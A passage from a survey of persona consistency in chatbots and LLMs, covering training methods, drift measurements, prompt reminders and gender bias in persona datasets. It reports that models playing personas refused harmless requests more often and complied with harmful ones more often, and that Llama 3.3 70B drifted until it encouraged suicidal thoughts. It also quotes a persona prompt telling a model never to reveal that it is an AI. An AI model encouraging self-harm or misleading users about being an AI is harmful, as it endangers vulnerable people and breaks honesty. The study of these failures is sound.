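Reranking works only if the model has already produced a good candidate. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, used the classifier to train the model that writes the replies. Because the classifier needs a complete reply and the usual training gradient cannot pass through the choice of individual words, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to choose words that led to high rewards.

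Their reward combines two parts:

R = 0.4 · R₁ + 0.6 · (max E − max C)

R₁ is the probability, according to a second classifier, that a human wrote the reply. E and C are the NLI classifier's confidences in entailment and contradiction, with each maximum taken over all persona sentences. Without the R₁ term, a reply that clearly states a persona fact scores nearly 0.6, a clear contradiction scores nearly −0.6, and a greeting scores about zero.

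| Reward | Entailing replies | Contradictory replies | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 12.1% | 34.5 | 8.2% |
| NLI part only | 17.1% | 7.2% | 41.3 | 5.2% |
| Both parts | 19.1% | 5.6% | 29.9 | 12.8% |

The NLI part alone reduced contradictions but made the replies less fluent and more repetitive. Adding the naturalness part fixed both problems. Song and colleagues' model contradicted the persona in 5.6 percent of its replies, compared with 9.0 percent for the best competing model. They measured these percentages with a different classifier from the one that gave the rewards. It counted a reply as entailing if the reply agreed with any persona sentence, even if it contradicted another. They could not confirm the gain with human ratings because the judges found most of the sampled replies neutral.

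Unlikelihood training adds the missing penalty directly to the loss. Li and colleagues used Dialogue NLI's entailing and neutral pairs as examples to imitate, and its contradictions as examples to avoid. For a contradictory reply with words z₁ to z_T, the extra loss is:

L_UL = −Σₜ log(1 − p(zₜ | x, z₁ … zₜ₋₁))

The total loss is L_MLE + α L_UL, where L_UL is the penalty for contradictory replies and α sets its weight. A word in the contradictory reply adds 2.3 to L_UL if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, but only 0.1 if the probability is 0.1.

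After this training, the average perplexity of contradictory sentences rose from 12.5 to 248.9, and the model preferred neutral sentences to contradictory ones 78 percent of the time, up from 18 percent. Perplexity on ordinary ConvAI2 replies barely rose, from 11.4 to 11.9. The model had learned to use context rather than simply avoid certain words, since "I love running" had a perplexity of 227 after a statement that the speaker did not like running, but 3 after a statement that the speaker did. The effect was weaker in full dialogues, where the perplexity of contradictions rose from 35.9 to 63.5.

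Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) point out in *I like fish, especially dolphins* that this experiment did not measure how often the model's own replies contained contradictions. Shea and Yu add that the method treats neutral and entailing replies as equally good, and that penalizing individual words can make replies incoherent. In the real estate example, only "fifteen" is wrong, but the loss lowers the probability of every word in the sentence.

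Shea and Yu instead gave whole replies a reward of 1 for entailing a persona sentence and −1 for contradicting it. They took about 42,000 human-written replies from PersonaChat and based the rewards on Dialogue NLI's labels, so the model did not need to generate any replies during training. They trained BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta, this way and compared two methods of weighting the examples. GOLD, an existing method, weights every example by the probability the model currently gives it. VaRMI, which Shea and Yu introduced, uses that probability only for contradicting replies and gives all entailing replies full weight.

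On a Dialogue NLI test, the chatbot ranked a contradictory response first in 30.6 percent of cases before training, 19.9 percent after training with GOLD and 20.3 percent with VaRMI. With a version of the reward system from Song and colleagues, the rate was 31.2 percent, no better than before training. Thirty people then chatted with each model and rated it from 1 to 5.

| Model | Consistency with persona | Quality |
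|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 3.67 | 3.20 |
| With GOLD | 4.30 | 2.77 |
| With VaRMI | 3.97 | 3.33 |

The model with the highest consistency had the lowest quality. Several users complained that the GOLD version ignored what they had just said and talked about its persona instead.

Lee and colleagues aimed to teach the model which persona sentences matter for the next reply. Their system, MoCoRP, has an NLI classifier compare each persona sentence with the real reply during training. The dialogue model, a pretrained transformer called BART, learns to predict the classifier's three scores from the persona and the conversation alone. It converts its predictions into a vector that it uses when it starts writing. The training loss is:

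L = L_LM + L_RS + 0.1 · L_RP

The loss terms train the model to predict the words of the reply, pick the real reply from a set of candidates, and match the classifier's scores. After training, the model no longer needs the classifier.

MoCoRP's gains on ConvAI2 were small. Its consistency score was about 16.0, against 15.0 for BART with ordinary training, and its hits@1 was 90.7 percent against 90.5. For large language models, Lee and colleagues had one model draft a reply, labeled each persona sentence by its relation to the draft, and put those labels in a second model's prompt. In the fully trained versions, consistency rose from 17.35 to 17.78 for Llama 3 and from 18.57 to 18.62 for Mistral, but fell from 21.20 to 20.70 for Qwen2.

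The consistency score adds one point for every persona sentence that a reply entails and subtracts one for every one it contradicts. Like the three-point rating scale described earlier, it rewards a model for mentioning its persona more often. The classifier that guided MoCoRP's training was also used to compute the score.

### What the classifiers miss

An experiment by Nie and colleagues shows that using the same classifier to select replies and to evaluate them can greatly exaggerate the improvement. They trained a contradiction detector on dialogues in which people had deliberately contradicted themselves, then used it to rerank 40 sampled replies from the first BlenderBot. Contradictions fell from 29.0 to 1.1 percent according to the detector, but only from 31.8 to 25.6 percent according to human judges. Reranking did help, but most of the apparent improvement came from choosing replies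 whose contradictions the detector missed.

Detectors trained on Dialogue NLI are also unreliable outside PersonaChat. Nie and colleagues ran one on 8,933 utterances from conversations between people and chatbots, 381 of which were self-contradictions. It caught 65 percent of the contradictions, but about five out of six utterances it flagged were not contradictions. Their own detector caught 74 percent, and three out of four utterances it flagged were not contradictions. If used as a reward in training, such a detector would often penalize good replies.

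Dialogue NLI represents every contradiction as a pair of sentences, so a detector that checks only pairs can miss a contradiction that involves three. If a persona contains "I have two pets" and "I have a cat", the reply "My two dogs are asleep" is compatible with each sentence but not with both. Checking pairs can also miss a contradiction that depends on the other speaker's words, such as answering "No, never" when asked about owning a cat. Nie and colleagues nevertheless found that checking pairs worked better on real chatbot conversations than reading the whole conversation at once, with 85 percent accuracy against 70. When they deleted the earlier lines that the last utterance had contradicted, the whole-conversation detector still reported a contradiction about two thirds of the time, apparently because it had learned what contradictory sentences tend to look like.

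Comparing replies only with the persona misses contradictions between details the model makes up. *Improving Personality Consistency in Conversation by Persona Extending* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a persona that does not mention family. Asked about its family, the model says it has four grandchildren, then that it might be single all its life. Neither reply contradicts the persona. Before the model replies, the paper's method adds a persona sentence that is relevant to the question and, according to an NLI model, compatible with the existing ones.

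Vague replies get a perfect score on a measure that counts only contradictions. Rewarding entailment discourages such replies but can produce a chatbot that keeps reciting its persona, as happened with GOLD. By the measure Song and colleagues used, only 48 percent of the human replies in PersonaChat's test set entailed something in the persona, so pushing a model towards 100 percent would make it less like a person.

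Large language models can now replace the NLI classifier. Abdulhai and colleagues used the persona consistency score described earlier, with a language model as judge, as the reward for training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The score rose by 58.5 percent in open-ended conversation, 20.6 percent when the model played a student and 37.6 percent when it played a patient in counseling. The reward was again the main measure of success, though they report that human ratings also improved. In open-ended conversation, the judge agreed with people about persona consistency 75 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another 71 percent of the time, so some of the judge's apparent errors may be cases on which people disagree too. Abdulhai and colleagues also warn that the reward may penalize justified changes. A patient whose persona describes depression might reasonably sound more hopeful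 after a good counseling session, but the judge compares every reply with the original description.

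## Keeping a persona through a long conversation with a large language model

### The persona moves into the prompt

PersonaChat models learned to use a persona from thousands of dialogues in which people acted one out. A large language model needs no such training. The developer writes the persona into the system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's first message and that stays at the top of the conversation. The developer can change the character by editing this text.

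The persona prompt in *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) is typical. It names a character, describes it briefly, and tells the model to speak from the character's perspective, engage with the user's questions and never reveal that it is an AI.

A large language model already has a character before it receives a persona in the system prompt. After the initial training on text, developers train the model to answer as a helpful AI assistant, a stage called post-training. The chatbots of the 2010s averaged over everyone in their training data, whereas a post-trained model gives most weight to one speaker, the assistant. The system prompt has to outweigh that speaker in every reply.

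The typical failure has accordingly changed to what researchers call persona drift, a gradual departure from the assigned persona. For example, a developer might set up a model as a tutor that teaches by asking questions, but an hour later it is simply handing out answers. Those answers may all be correct and contradict no stated fact, even though the model has stopped acting as the tutor the developer set up.

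### Asking the same questions again

One way to measure drift is to question the model about its persona before a conversation and again during it. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, do this with pairs of models. One plays a client with a job, a mood and a reason for seeking advice, and the other responds. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before the conversation, ask the client a set of probe questions about its concerns, emotions and motivations, and keep the answers, A₀.
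2. Let the two models talk until turn t.
3. Ask the client the same questions again and keep the new answers, Aₜ.
4. Turn both sets of answers into vectors with an embedding model, E, which gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, and compute the distance between them:

driftₜ = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

If the client's answers keep their meaning, the cosine stays near 1 and the drift near 0. A cosine of 0.85 gives a drift of 0.15. Repeating steps 2 to 4 at later turns produces a curve that shows whether drift grows steadily or jumps early and then settles.

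Like the persona consistency score described earlier, this distance penalizes justified changes, such as an anxious client growing calmer after good advice. It also compares the model with its own first answers, so a model that misread its persona from the start could score perfectly.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) avoid both problems in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* by using instructions that a short program can check. For example, one system prompt tells the model to always reply in French. At each round, the researchers take the transcript, replace the other speaker's message with a probe such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?", and have a language detector score the reply from 0 to 1. They never add the probe to the original conversation, so it cannot affect later rounds. The drawback is a narrower idea of a persona. The 100 system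 prompts include characters, but also output formats, facts to remember and languages to speak.

They tested LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, and found significant drift within eight rounds. Both models are now several generations old.

### More than a hundred rounds in character

Luz de Araujo and colleagues extended the test to conversations of over 100 rounds, longer than 99.99 percent of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. They used seven models: two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott. As a baseline, they also ran each model once without a persona.

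There were two kinds of conversation. In persona-directed conversations, the user interviewed the character about its childhood, work and opinions. In goal-oriented conversations, the user made requests taken from real conversations, such as requests for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. The user's messages were the same for every model and character.

The researchers cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the full dialogue, and placed each test question after each of the ten histories, because holding a new 100-round conversation for every question would have cost too much. A question asked after 50 rounds therefore differs from the same question asked at the start only in what precedes it. Another language model scored most of the replies. On 250 ratings, it agreed substantially with one of the researchers, with a Cohen's kappa of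 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The models kept to their characters less well on every measure as the conversations went on. They made more mistakes about the character's background, sounded less like the character, and more often mentioned being a language model. The decline was steeper in goal-oriented conversations. In personality interviews, the models' answers moved away from the character's known traits and towards the answers the same model gave without a persona. The wording of replies with and without a persona also became more alike, with 41 percent fewer word patterns distinguishing them by the last round. Larger models declined less, but even the largest declined significantly.

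Models with a persona followed general instructions, such as converting a decimal number to binary, less well than the baseline. They were also usually less accurate on a benchmark of precise constraints on the wording of a reply. In the interviews, their answers to general instructions improved towards the baseline as the persona faded. In the goal-oriented conversations, quality rose at first and then fell, with or without a persona, so a long series of unrelated tasks seems to have lowered quality by itself.

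Safety changed in a similar way. At the start, models with a persona were more likely than the baseline to comply with harmful requests and more likely to refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemini refused to give Minnie Mouse's home address when playing the sarcastic teenager Juno MacGuff, but without a persona it said she lived in Mickey's Toontown. Over the conversation, the models refused more harmful requests, approaching the baseline. In the interviews, they also refused more harmless ones. For example, Gemma 3 27B, playing the character Mary Sibley, at first helped stage a massacre for a TV show but declined after 102 rounds.

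An apparent gain in safety over a long conversation may therefore mean only that the model has stopped playing the character. Tests with one question and one answer, the usual way to study personas, measure the persona when it is strongest, so they may overstate its effect on someone who has been talking to the model for an hour.

### Why the persona fades

Li and colleagues proposed that the model pays less attention to its system prompt as the conversation grows. When a transformer writes a word, each of its attention heads spreads a total weight of 1 over all the earlier tokens (words or pieces of words). If the system prompt takes up the first n tokens, its share when the model writes token t is:

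π(t) = Σᵢ αₜᵢ, for i from 1 to n

where αₜᵢ is the weight on token i. If a head weighted all tokens equally, a 200-token prompt would get 20 percent of the weight after 1,000 tokens and 2 percent after 10,000.

The actual decline was less smooth. In one attention head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, across 12 conversations, the prompt's share of attention stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Li and colleagues explain this with a simplified geometric model in which generated words stay within the range of what is already in the context, while another speaker's words widen it.

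They call attention decay a hypothesis because they showed only that it occurs alongside drift. They also built a remedy, split-softmax, which raises the prompt's share of attention while the model generates text. It gave a better trade-off between stability and performance than repeating the prompt before each message. This result somewhat supports the hypothesis, but more attention to an instruction would probably make a model follow it better whatever caused the drift.

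Later experiments suggest that a conversation's content matters as well as its length. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found a steeper decline in goal-oriented conversations even after controlling for the number of tokens. The persona remained in the models' input throughout, because even the longest dialogues fitted well within each model's context window.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded their activations, the numbers a network computes as it writes. They subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the default assistant and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis shows how close the model is to its default character.

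The researchers then had other language models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models being tested had no system prompt, so the test measured how well they kept to the default assistant persona. They stayed close to it in conversations about coding and writing, but moved far from it when users worked through emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models in the persona. They moved away from it when users described their distress, asked what being an AI feels like, or asked for writing in a particular voice.

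The user's latest message alone explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. The position depended mainly on what the user had just written, and much less on the model's earlier position. A slow decline in attention would not produce that pattern.

Coding questions and requests for checklists keep a model close to the assistant, which would work against any other character. That could explain why models lose fictional characters faster in goal-oriented conversations, although neither experiment tested the connection. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found a similar drift toward the assistant when it gave DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a GPT model personas that clash with the assistant's manner. Over many turns the cold persona grew warmer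 in all three models, and the sarcastic one became less hostile, with the smallest change in Gemini.

The default character itself can shift quickly. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real sessions between people and a coding agent, some thousands of steps long. At various points they copied the session, asked the copy a personal question and then discarded the copy. When asked for its favorite programming language, a model might say it has no preferences in a fresh chat but answer "Python" after a long session.

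To separate the effect of content from that of length, they asked the same question after the real session and after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the trained assistant. On one session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. Across all sessions, the difference was already present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly.

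The size of this effect is uncertain. Over all 57 sessions, the average difference was 0.165 points in the main judge's scores, but its direction varied among five judges from different model families. Simple counts of hedging and expressions of preference, which need no judge, did shift. Ding and colleagues added some of the newest models in September 2026. Anthropic's Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 hardly shifted, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell in between.

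Lu and colleagues tested activation capping, a method for keeping a model from drifting out of its default assistant character. Whenever a reply's activations fall below a set minimum on the Assistant Axis, the method raises them to that minimum. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts, and capping prevented this. The method would not help a developer who wants the model to stay in some other character.

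### When the other speaker pulls the other way

A model can also drift from its own persona toward its conversation partner's. In Li and colleagues' experiment, both chatbots had instructions, and the one under test gradually began to follow its partner's. For example, a model told to answer in French tends to use less French and sound more joyful when it talks to a chatbot told to be joyful.

Abdulhai and colleagues describe two cases where drifting from the persona spoils a simulation. Language models playing students have switched, at a teacher's urging, from the learning style in their persona to one that was easier to teach. Models playing depressed patients have acted cured after a few sympathetic turns. Leins, Haase and colleagues suggest that training models to be agreeable may contribute by drawing them away from personas less agreeable than the assistant.

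Some of the drift between two models comes from how their messages are labeled. Chat models learn from transcripts in which every message is labeled "user" or "assistant". When two models talk, each message is one model's reply and the other's input, so with a single shared transcript, a model can fail to distinguish its own messages from the other's. Luo and Laban relabeled the history for each model before it replied, marking its own messages "self" and the other's "partner", without changing the wording or order.

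Relabeling the history nearly always reduced drift. For GPT-4o-mini, the distance between early and later answers about emotions fell by 0.042, a medium to large effect. For DeepSeek-V3.2, answers about motivation did not reliably improve. Relabeling had a larger effect on echoing, where a model drops its role and talks like its partner, such as a client who starts giving advice. Human annotators found echoing in 9 to 82 percent of the conversations they sampled with the ordinary history, depending on the pair of models, and in none of those with the relabeled history.

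Relabeling does not stop one model's style from influencing another's. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates between seven models and found that each settles into a characteristic style when talking to a copy of itself. In mixed pairs, Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. When two models chat, a drift score for one therefore depends partly on the other. Luz de Araujo and colleagues avoid this problem by using fixed user messages, but this also removes the back-and-forth in which a real user might challenge the persona.

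### When and how to remind the model

The obvious remedy is to repeat the persona. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested when to repeat it and what to say, using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6. Each model played a student with moderate or severe symptoms of ADHD telling a friend about the school day. There were 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each.

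After every four turns, four language models rated the latest exchange on 18 symptoms from a clinical questionnaire, giving a total between 0 and 54. Reminders of the persona came either at three fixed points or only when the total had moved by more than about four points from its level after the first four turns. The reminder was a two-sentence instruction to remember the persona, the full persona again, or a new instruction that a monitoring model wrote about the symptoms that had faded or become exaggerated.

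| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences, fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers the period after the eighth turn, when reminders could begin to have an effect. Every kind of reminder slowed the drift, but none stopped it. Waiting for drift to reach a threshold was not reliably better than a fixed schedule, and it usually took four or five reminders instead of three. Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than the two-sentence version.

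The specific instruction did best by a wide margin, but it had an advantage in the scoring. The monitor had access to ratings on the same 18 symptoms that decided the final result, so it could steer the model towards the questionnaire without making the student more convincing in other ways. The specific instruction was also the only kind of reminder that reflected what the speakers had just discussed.

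The scores measure how strongly the symptoms show in a few messages. A real student with ADHD would not necessarily sound distracted in every exchange with a friend, so part of the decline may be harmless. Leins and colleagues also warn that a stable portrayal is not necessarily accurate. If the model's first portrayal was a caricature, a reminder that restores it will preserve the caricature.

Repeating the whole persona every few turns is a sensible default for a developer with access only to the prompt, because it adds little overhead and needs no monitoring.

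### Personas that are harder to keep

The wording of a persona affects how often a model contradicts it. In *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation*, Jun and Lee (2025) sorted the persona sentences of ConvAI2 with a sentiment classifier and built profiles from only positive sentences, such as "I have four lovely sisters", or only negative ones, such as "I'm too short". Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters wrote about 58,000 dialogues between pairs of characters with these profiles. An NLI classifier of the kind described earlier then checked whether the utterances contradicted the personas.

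| Contradictions (%) | Original personas | Negative personas | Positive personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 14.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.3 | 13.5 | 8.8 |
| Ministral 8B | 10.6 | 9.9 | 5.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.1 | 13.6 | 7.6 |

All four models contradicted negative personas more often than positive ones. But they contradicted the original, unselected personas at least as often as the negative ones, and three models did so slightly more often. Positive personas therefore seem to be unusually easy to keep, rather than negative ones unusually hard, probably because a model trained to be pleasant can easily play someone who likes cooking and loves their family.

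Jun and Lee also found that the models brought up negative traits more insistently, which creates more chances for a contradiction. In one of their dialogues, a character whose persona includes "I don't eat green eggs" says it can eat anything. Some of the difference could come from the classifier, since negative sentences more often contain words like "not", which may make them harder to compare. Human raters also found negative personas less consistent, with an average score of 2.40 out of 3 compared with 2.51 for positive ones, but they judged only 40 dialogues of each kind.

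In these dialogues, a single prompt contained both characters, and the model wrote both sides at once. Having the model write one turn at a time, with only the speaker's persona in the prompt, cut contradictions from 15.0 to 7.9 percent in the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Putting the neutral and negative sentences first and asking the model to take extra care with them cut contradictions further, to 6.1 percent. With the same two changes, the rate for a similar version of Qwen fell from 11.7 to 10.5 and then to 7.5 percent. A good part of the inconsistency therefore came from how the developer arranged the prompt.

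The finding would matter for fairness if personas written for some social groups were gloomier than those written for others. Models would then portray those groups less consistently, even if the group label itself had no effect.

### How much of the original problem remains

Chatbots of the 2010s contradicted both their personas and themselves. Abdulhai and colleagues measured the two separately in conversations of 10 to 60 turns, using the scores for persona consistency and self-consistency defined earlier. They added a third measure for beliefs that shift without an outright contradiction. It starts from K questions about the persona, such as whether a patient is comfortable in crowds. Let aₖ be the answer that the persona implies and âₜₖ the answer that the conversation up to turn t implies. The judge J again gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise:

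Q&A consistency = (1/TK) · Σₜ Σₖ J(aₖ, âₜₖ)

If the same five questions are scored at each of ten turns, a patient who seems to enjoy crowds from the sixth turn on gets one question wrong five times and scores 45 out of 50.

| Role and model | Persona consistency | Self-consistency | Q&A consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, Llama 8B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Student, Gemma 2B | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
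| Student, Mistral 7B | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Patient, Llama 8B | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Patient, Gemma 2B | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Patient, Mistral 7B | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Chat partner, Llama 8B | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Chat partner, Gemma 2B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Chat partner, Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Self-consistency averages 0.91 and persona consistency 0.74, even though self-consistency is formally the stricter test, since a reply fails if it contradicts any earlier one. The students Gemma simulated rarely contradicted themselves, but nearly half of their replies did not fit the persona in the prompt.

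The Q&A scores deserve less weight because the judge's scores in open-ended conversation matched people's only 50 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for self-consistency.

Training can close much of the gap. The reinforcement learning described earlier, which rewarded persona consistency, raised Llama's score more than either of two methods that learn from existing examples and need less computation. The score also stayed high as conversations grew longer. But this approach returns to training a model specifically to keep its persona, which writing the persona into a prompt was supposed to make unnecessary.

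Older chatbots might claim to be a lawyer in one answer and a doctor in the next. That fault now looks uncommon in ordinary conversation, even among small models, with Llama scoring 0.99 for self-consistency as a chat partner. Staying in an assigned character is still difficult, even for newer models. In Leins and colleagues' test of four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the student's symptoms faded by an average of 72 percent in 28 turns when nobody repeated the persona. The results for GPT-6 and Opus 5 concern the default assistant, so we don't yet know how long those models can keep up a different character.

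## Gender bias in the written personas and dialogues that models learn from

Before developers could describe a character in a prompt, models learned how characters talk from the people who invented them and acted them out. If those people wrote women as wives who clean, the model learned to imitate that. In *Queens are Powerful too*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019) traced gender bias from the personas to the dialogues and then to the trained model.

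### Counting men and women

Dinan and colleagues mostly studied LIGHT, a collection of dialogues from a text-based fantasy game. Pairs of paid workers talked in character, each playing a role, such as a farmer or a witch, with a short persona. The researchers compared LIGHT with ConvAI2, the competition version of PersonaChat. Annotators labeled each character's gender, choosing "neutral" if the persona did not make it explicit. The researchers also used an existing list to count gendered words, such as "king" and "she".

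| | LIGHT | ConvAI2 |
|---|---|---|
| Male characters | 258 | 1,048 |
| Female characters | 159 | 1,109 |
| Neutral characters | 1,460 | 4,214 |
| References to men in personas | 1,238 | 1,148 |
| References to women in personas | 439 | 1,283 |
| Male share of gendered words in dialogues | 73.4% | 50.05% |

Of the six dialogue datasets compared, LIGHT had the highest male share and ConvAI2 had the most even split. LIGHT's medieval setting probably encouraged the imbalance, though the workers did not have to recreate medieval gender roles in a fantasy world. ConvAI2's total of 6,371 probably includes some characters several times, since workers invented only 1,155 characters for PersonaChat.

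A dataset with equal numbers of male and female words can still contain stereotypes. ConvAI2's figures would look the same if every woman in it were a nurse and every man an engineer. A stereotyped persona can even improve the balance. One "wife" persona in LIGHT describes a woman whose family married her off, and who cooks and cleans so that her husband will have something to eat when he returns from work. Apart from the label "wife", the only gendered words in the persona are male ("husband", "he" and "his"). Adding it to a dataset with too few male words would bring the counts closer to equal.

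Screening for offensive content did not remove gender bias from the LIGHT personas. Three annotators checked the personas, and the researchers removed any that at least one annotator had flagged as offensive or possibly offensive, which was just over 2 percent. But the annotators flagged none of the seven personas that the paper presents as examples of gender bias. These include a daughter who spends most of her time on chores and a woman who sells sex in a tavern and is dying of syphilis.

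A gender stereotype may be visible only when personas are compared, since a persona of a woman who does housework is not offensive on its own. For example, farmer Bob's persona describes his childhood and his love of the earth, while his wife's describes her as farmer Bob's wife, who helps him every day. An annotator judging one persona at a time could easily accept both.

### From the persona to the conversation

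In one LIGHT dialogue, the wife who was married off meets a merchant. She remarks on the dust and tells him the room will take a while to clean. He sets up his booth anyway. When she says she will keep cleaning, he calls it a good idea and adds that they should both do their jobs. She objects to his tone. She talks about little except cleaning, and the merchant treats it as her job, so the stereotype shapes his lines as well as hers.

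The persona mentions only the woman's marriage and housework, so the worker playing her had little else to base the dialogue on. The dialogue shows how a stereotype can pass from a persona into a conversation, but the paper does not measure how often this happens.

### From the conversation to the model

Dinan and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer that had been pretrained on Reddit conversations, using LIGHT as the fine-tuning data. They sorted the test examples into four groups by whether the human reply contained female words, male words, both or neither. When the human reply contained only female words, 78 percent of the gendered words in the model's replies were still male. In the other groups, the figure was between 80 and 90 percent.

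The model amplified the bias in its data. If replies in the four groups are about equally long, the published figures imply that about 88 percent of the model's gendered words were male, compared with 73 percent in the human replies. In one case, the model wrote, "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom."

Early chatbots gave "consensus" answers because they preferred likely replies, and the same preference may explain much of this. If "king" is the right word 70 percent of the time and "queen" 30 percent, a model that always picks the more likely word writes "king" every time.

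Fine-tuning the Reddit model on ConvAI2, a gender-balanced dataset, did not make its output balanced. Where the human reply had only female words, 53 percent of the gendered words were male for the Reddit model without LIGHT training and 52 percent for a version fine-tuned on ConvAI2. Where the human reply had no gendered words, 71 percent of the ConvAI2 version's gendered words were still male. This may be because of what the model had learned from Reddit or because the test conversations included many kings and knights.

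### Three repairs

Dinan and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the bias:

1. **Swapping gendered words.** A program copies every dialogue that contains a gendered word and replaces each such word with its counterpart, so "grandmother" becomes "grandfather" and "she" becomes "he". The model trains on both versions and sees the two genders in the same situations. The method is cheap, but it can produce ungrammatical sentences and misses words that are not on the list.
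2. **Collecting new personas and dialogues.** Workers first rewrote each gendered persona for the opposite gender, turning a king into a queen but leaving the rest of the description alone. Others wrote new characters, with a female adventurer as an example and instructions to avoid stereotypes. They still produced three times as many men as women, so the researchers left out male characters to bring the dataset close to balance, at 646 female and 608 male. Finally, workers played these characters in 507 new dialogues, with encouragement to assume that men and women were equals in the fantasy world.
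3. **Adding control tokens.** Before training, a program checks which of the four groups each human reply belongs to and adds a marker for that group to the model's input. The model learns to associate each marker with a kind of reply. The developer can then choose the marker, for example the one for replies with no gendered words.

The table shows each repair alone and all three together, with F1, the word-overlap score used in ConvAI2, in the last column.

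| Model | Gendered words where the human reply has none | Male share where the human reply has only female words | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 2.37% | 78.0% | 11.42 |
| Swapped words | 0.88% | 56.2% | 11.62 |
| New personas and dialogues | 2.76% | 72.1% | 10.44 |
| Control tokens | 0.14% | 2.7% | 11.38 |
| All three | 0.14% | 7.1% | 11.99 |

The results in the last two rows are inflated because the marker in this test indicated which kind of gendered words the human reply contained. They show that the model follows the marker. Without the marker, swapping words had a far larger effect than collecting new data, probably because the new dialogues added only about 6 percent to the dataset.

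A fairer test of the combined model uses the neutral marker for every reply. In that test, gendered words made up less than 0.25 percent of its output in all four groups, and its F1 was 11.61, slightly above the unrepaired model's. A developer can therefore remove almost all gendered words without measurably reducing word overlap.

Human evaluators found it harder to guess the speaker's gender in conversations from the combined model set to neutral than in conversations from the unrepaired model, and they rated both models as equally engaging. This addresses the concern that the repairs would make the model dull by replacing words like "witch" with words like "person". Dinan and colleagues did not ask the evaluators whether the characters were stereotyped, because they had found that asking about gender worked better than asking directly about sexism or bias.

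The repairs also seem to have reduced offensive language overall. An automatic classifier labeled 14.25 percent of the unrepaired model's replies as offensive, compared with 10.37 percent of the combined model's and 13.0 percent of the human replies. The paper does not report whom the offensive replies targeted, so we cannot tell whether women and men benefited equally.

### What the repairs do not touch

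All three of these measurements could improve even if the wife kept talking about housework. Her remark that the room will take a while to clean contains no gendered word, so a model set to neutral could still produce it. The word lists also omit "hag" and "wench", which are common in LIGHT.

None of the repairs addresses race or class, although the annotators could flag a persona as racist or classist. A program can swap a character's gender unusually easily because English has so many paired words, such as "king" and "queen." There is no comparable list for rewriting a poor character as a rich one, and changing "servant" to "lord" would change the whole scene.

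### When a language model writes the personas

Developers now often use language models to write personas, then train other models on them. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) reports that NVIDIA used its synthetic personas of Americans in chat and safety training data for its Nemotron 3 Super model. Any stereotypes in such personas could reach a new model through its training data, as with those in LIGHT.

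In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) audited 12 models from OpenAI and Mistral. They collected 10,000 profiles from each model by repeatedly asking it to "brainstorm 20 diverse user profiles". Each profile gave a name, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation, followed by a social class, education, occupation and main interest. They then calculated 16 scores, which measure how strongly each of the first four attributes was associated with each of the last four.

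The measure is Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (n · min(k − 1, r − 1)))

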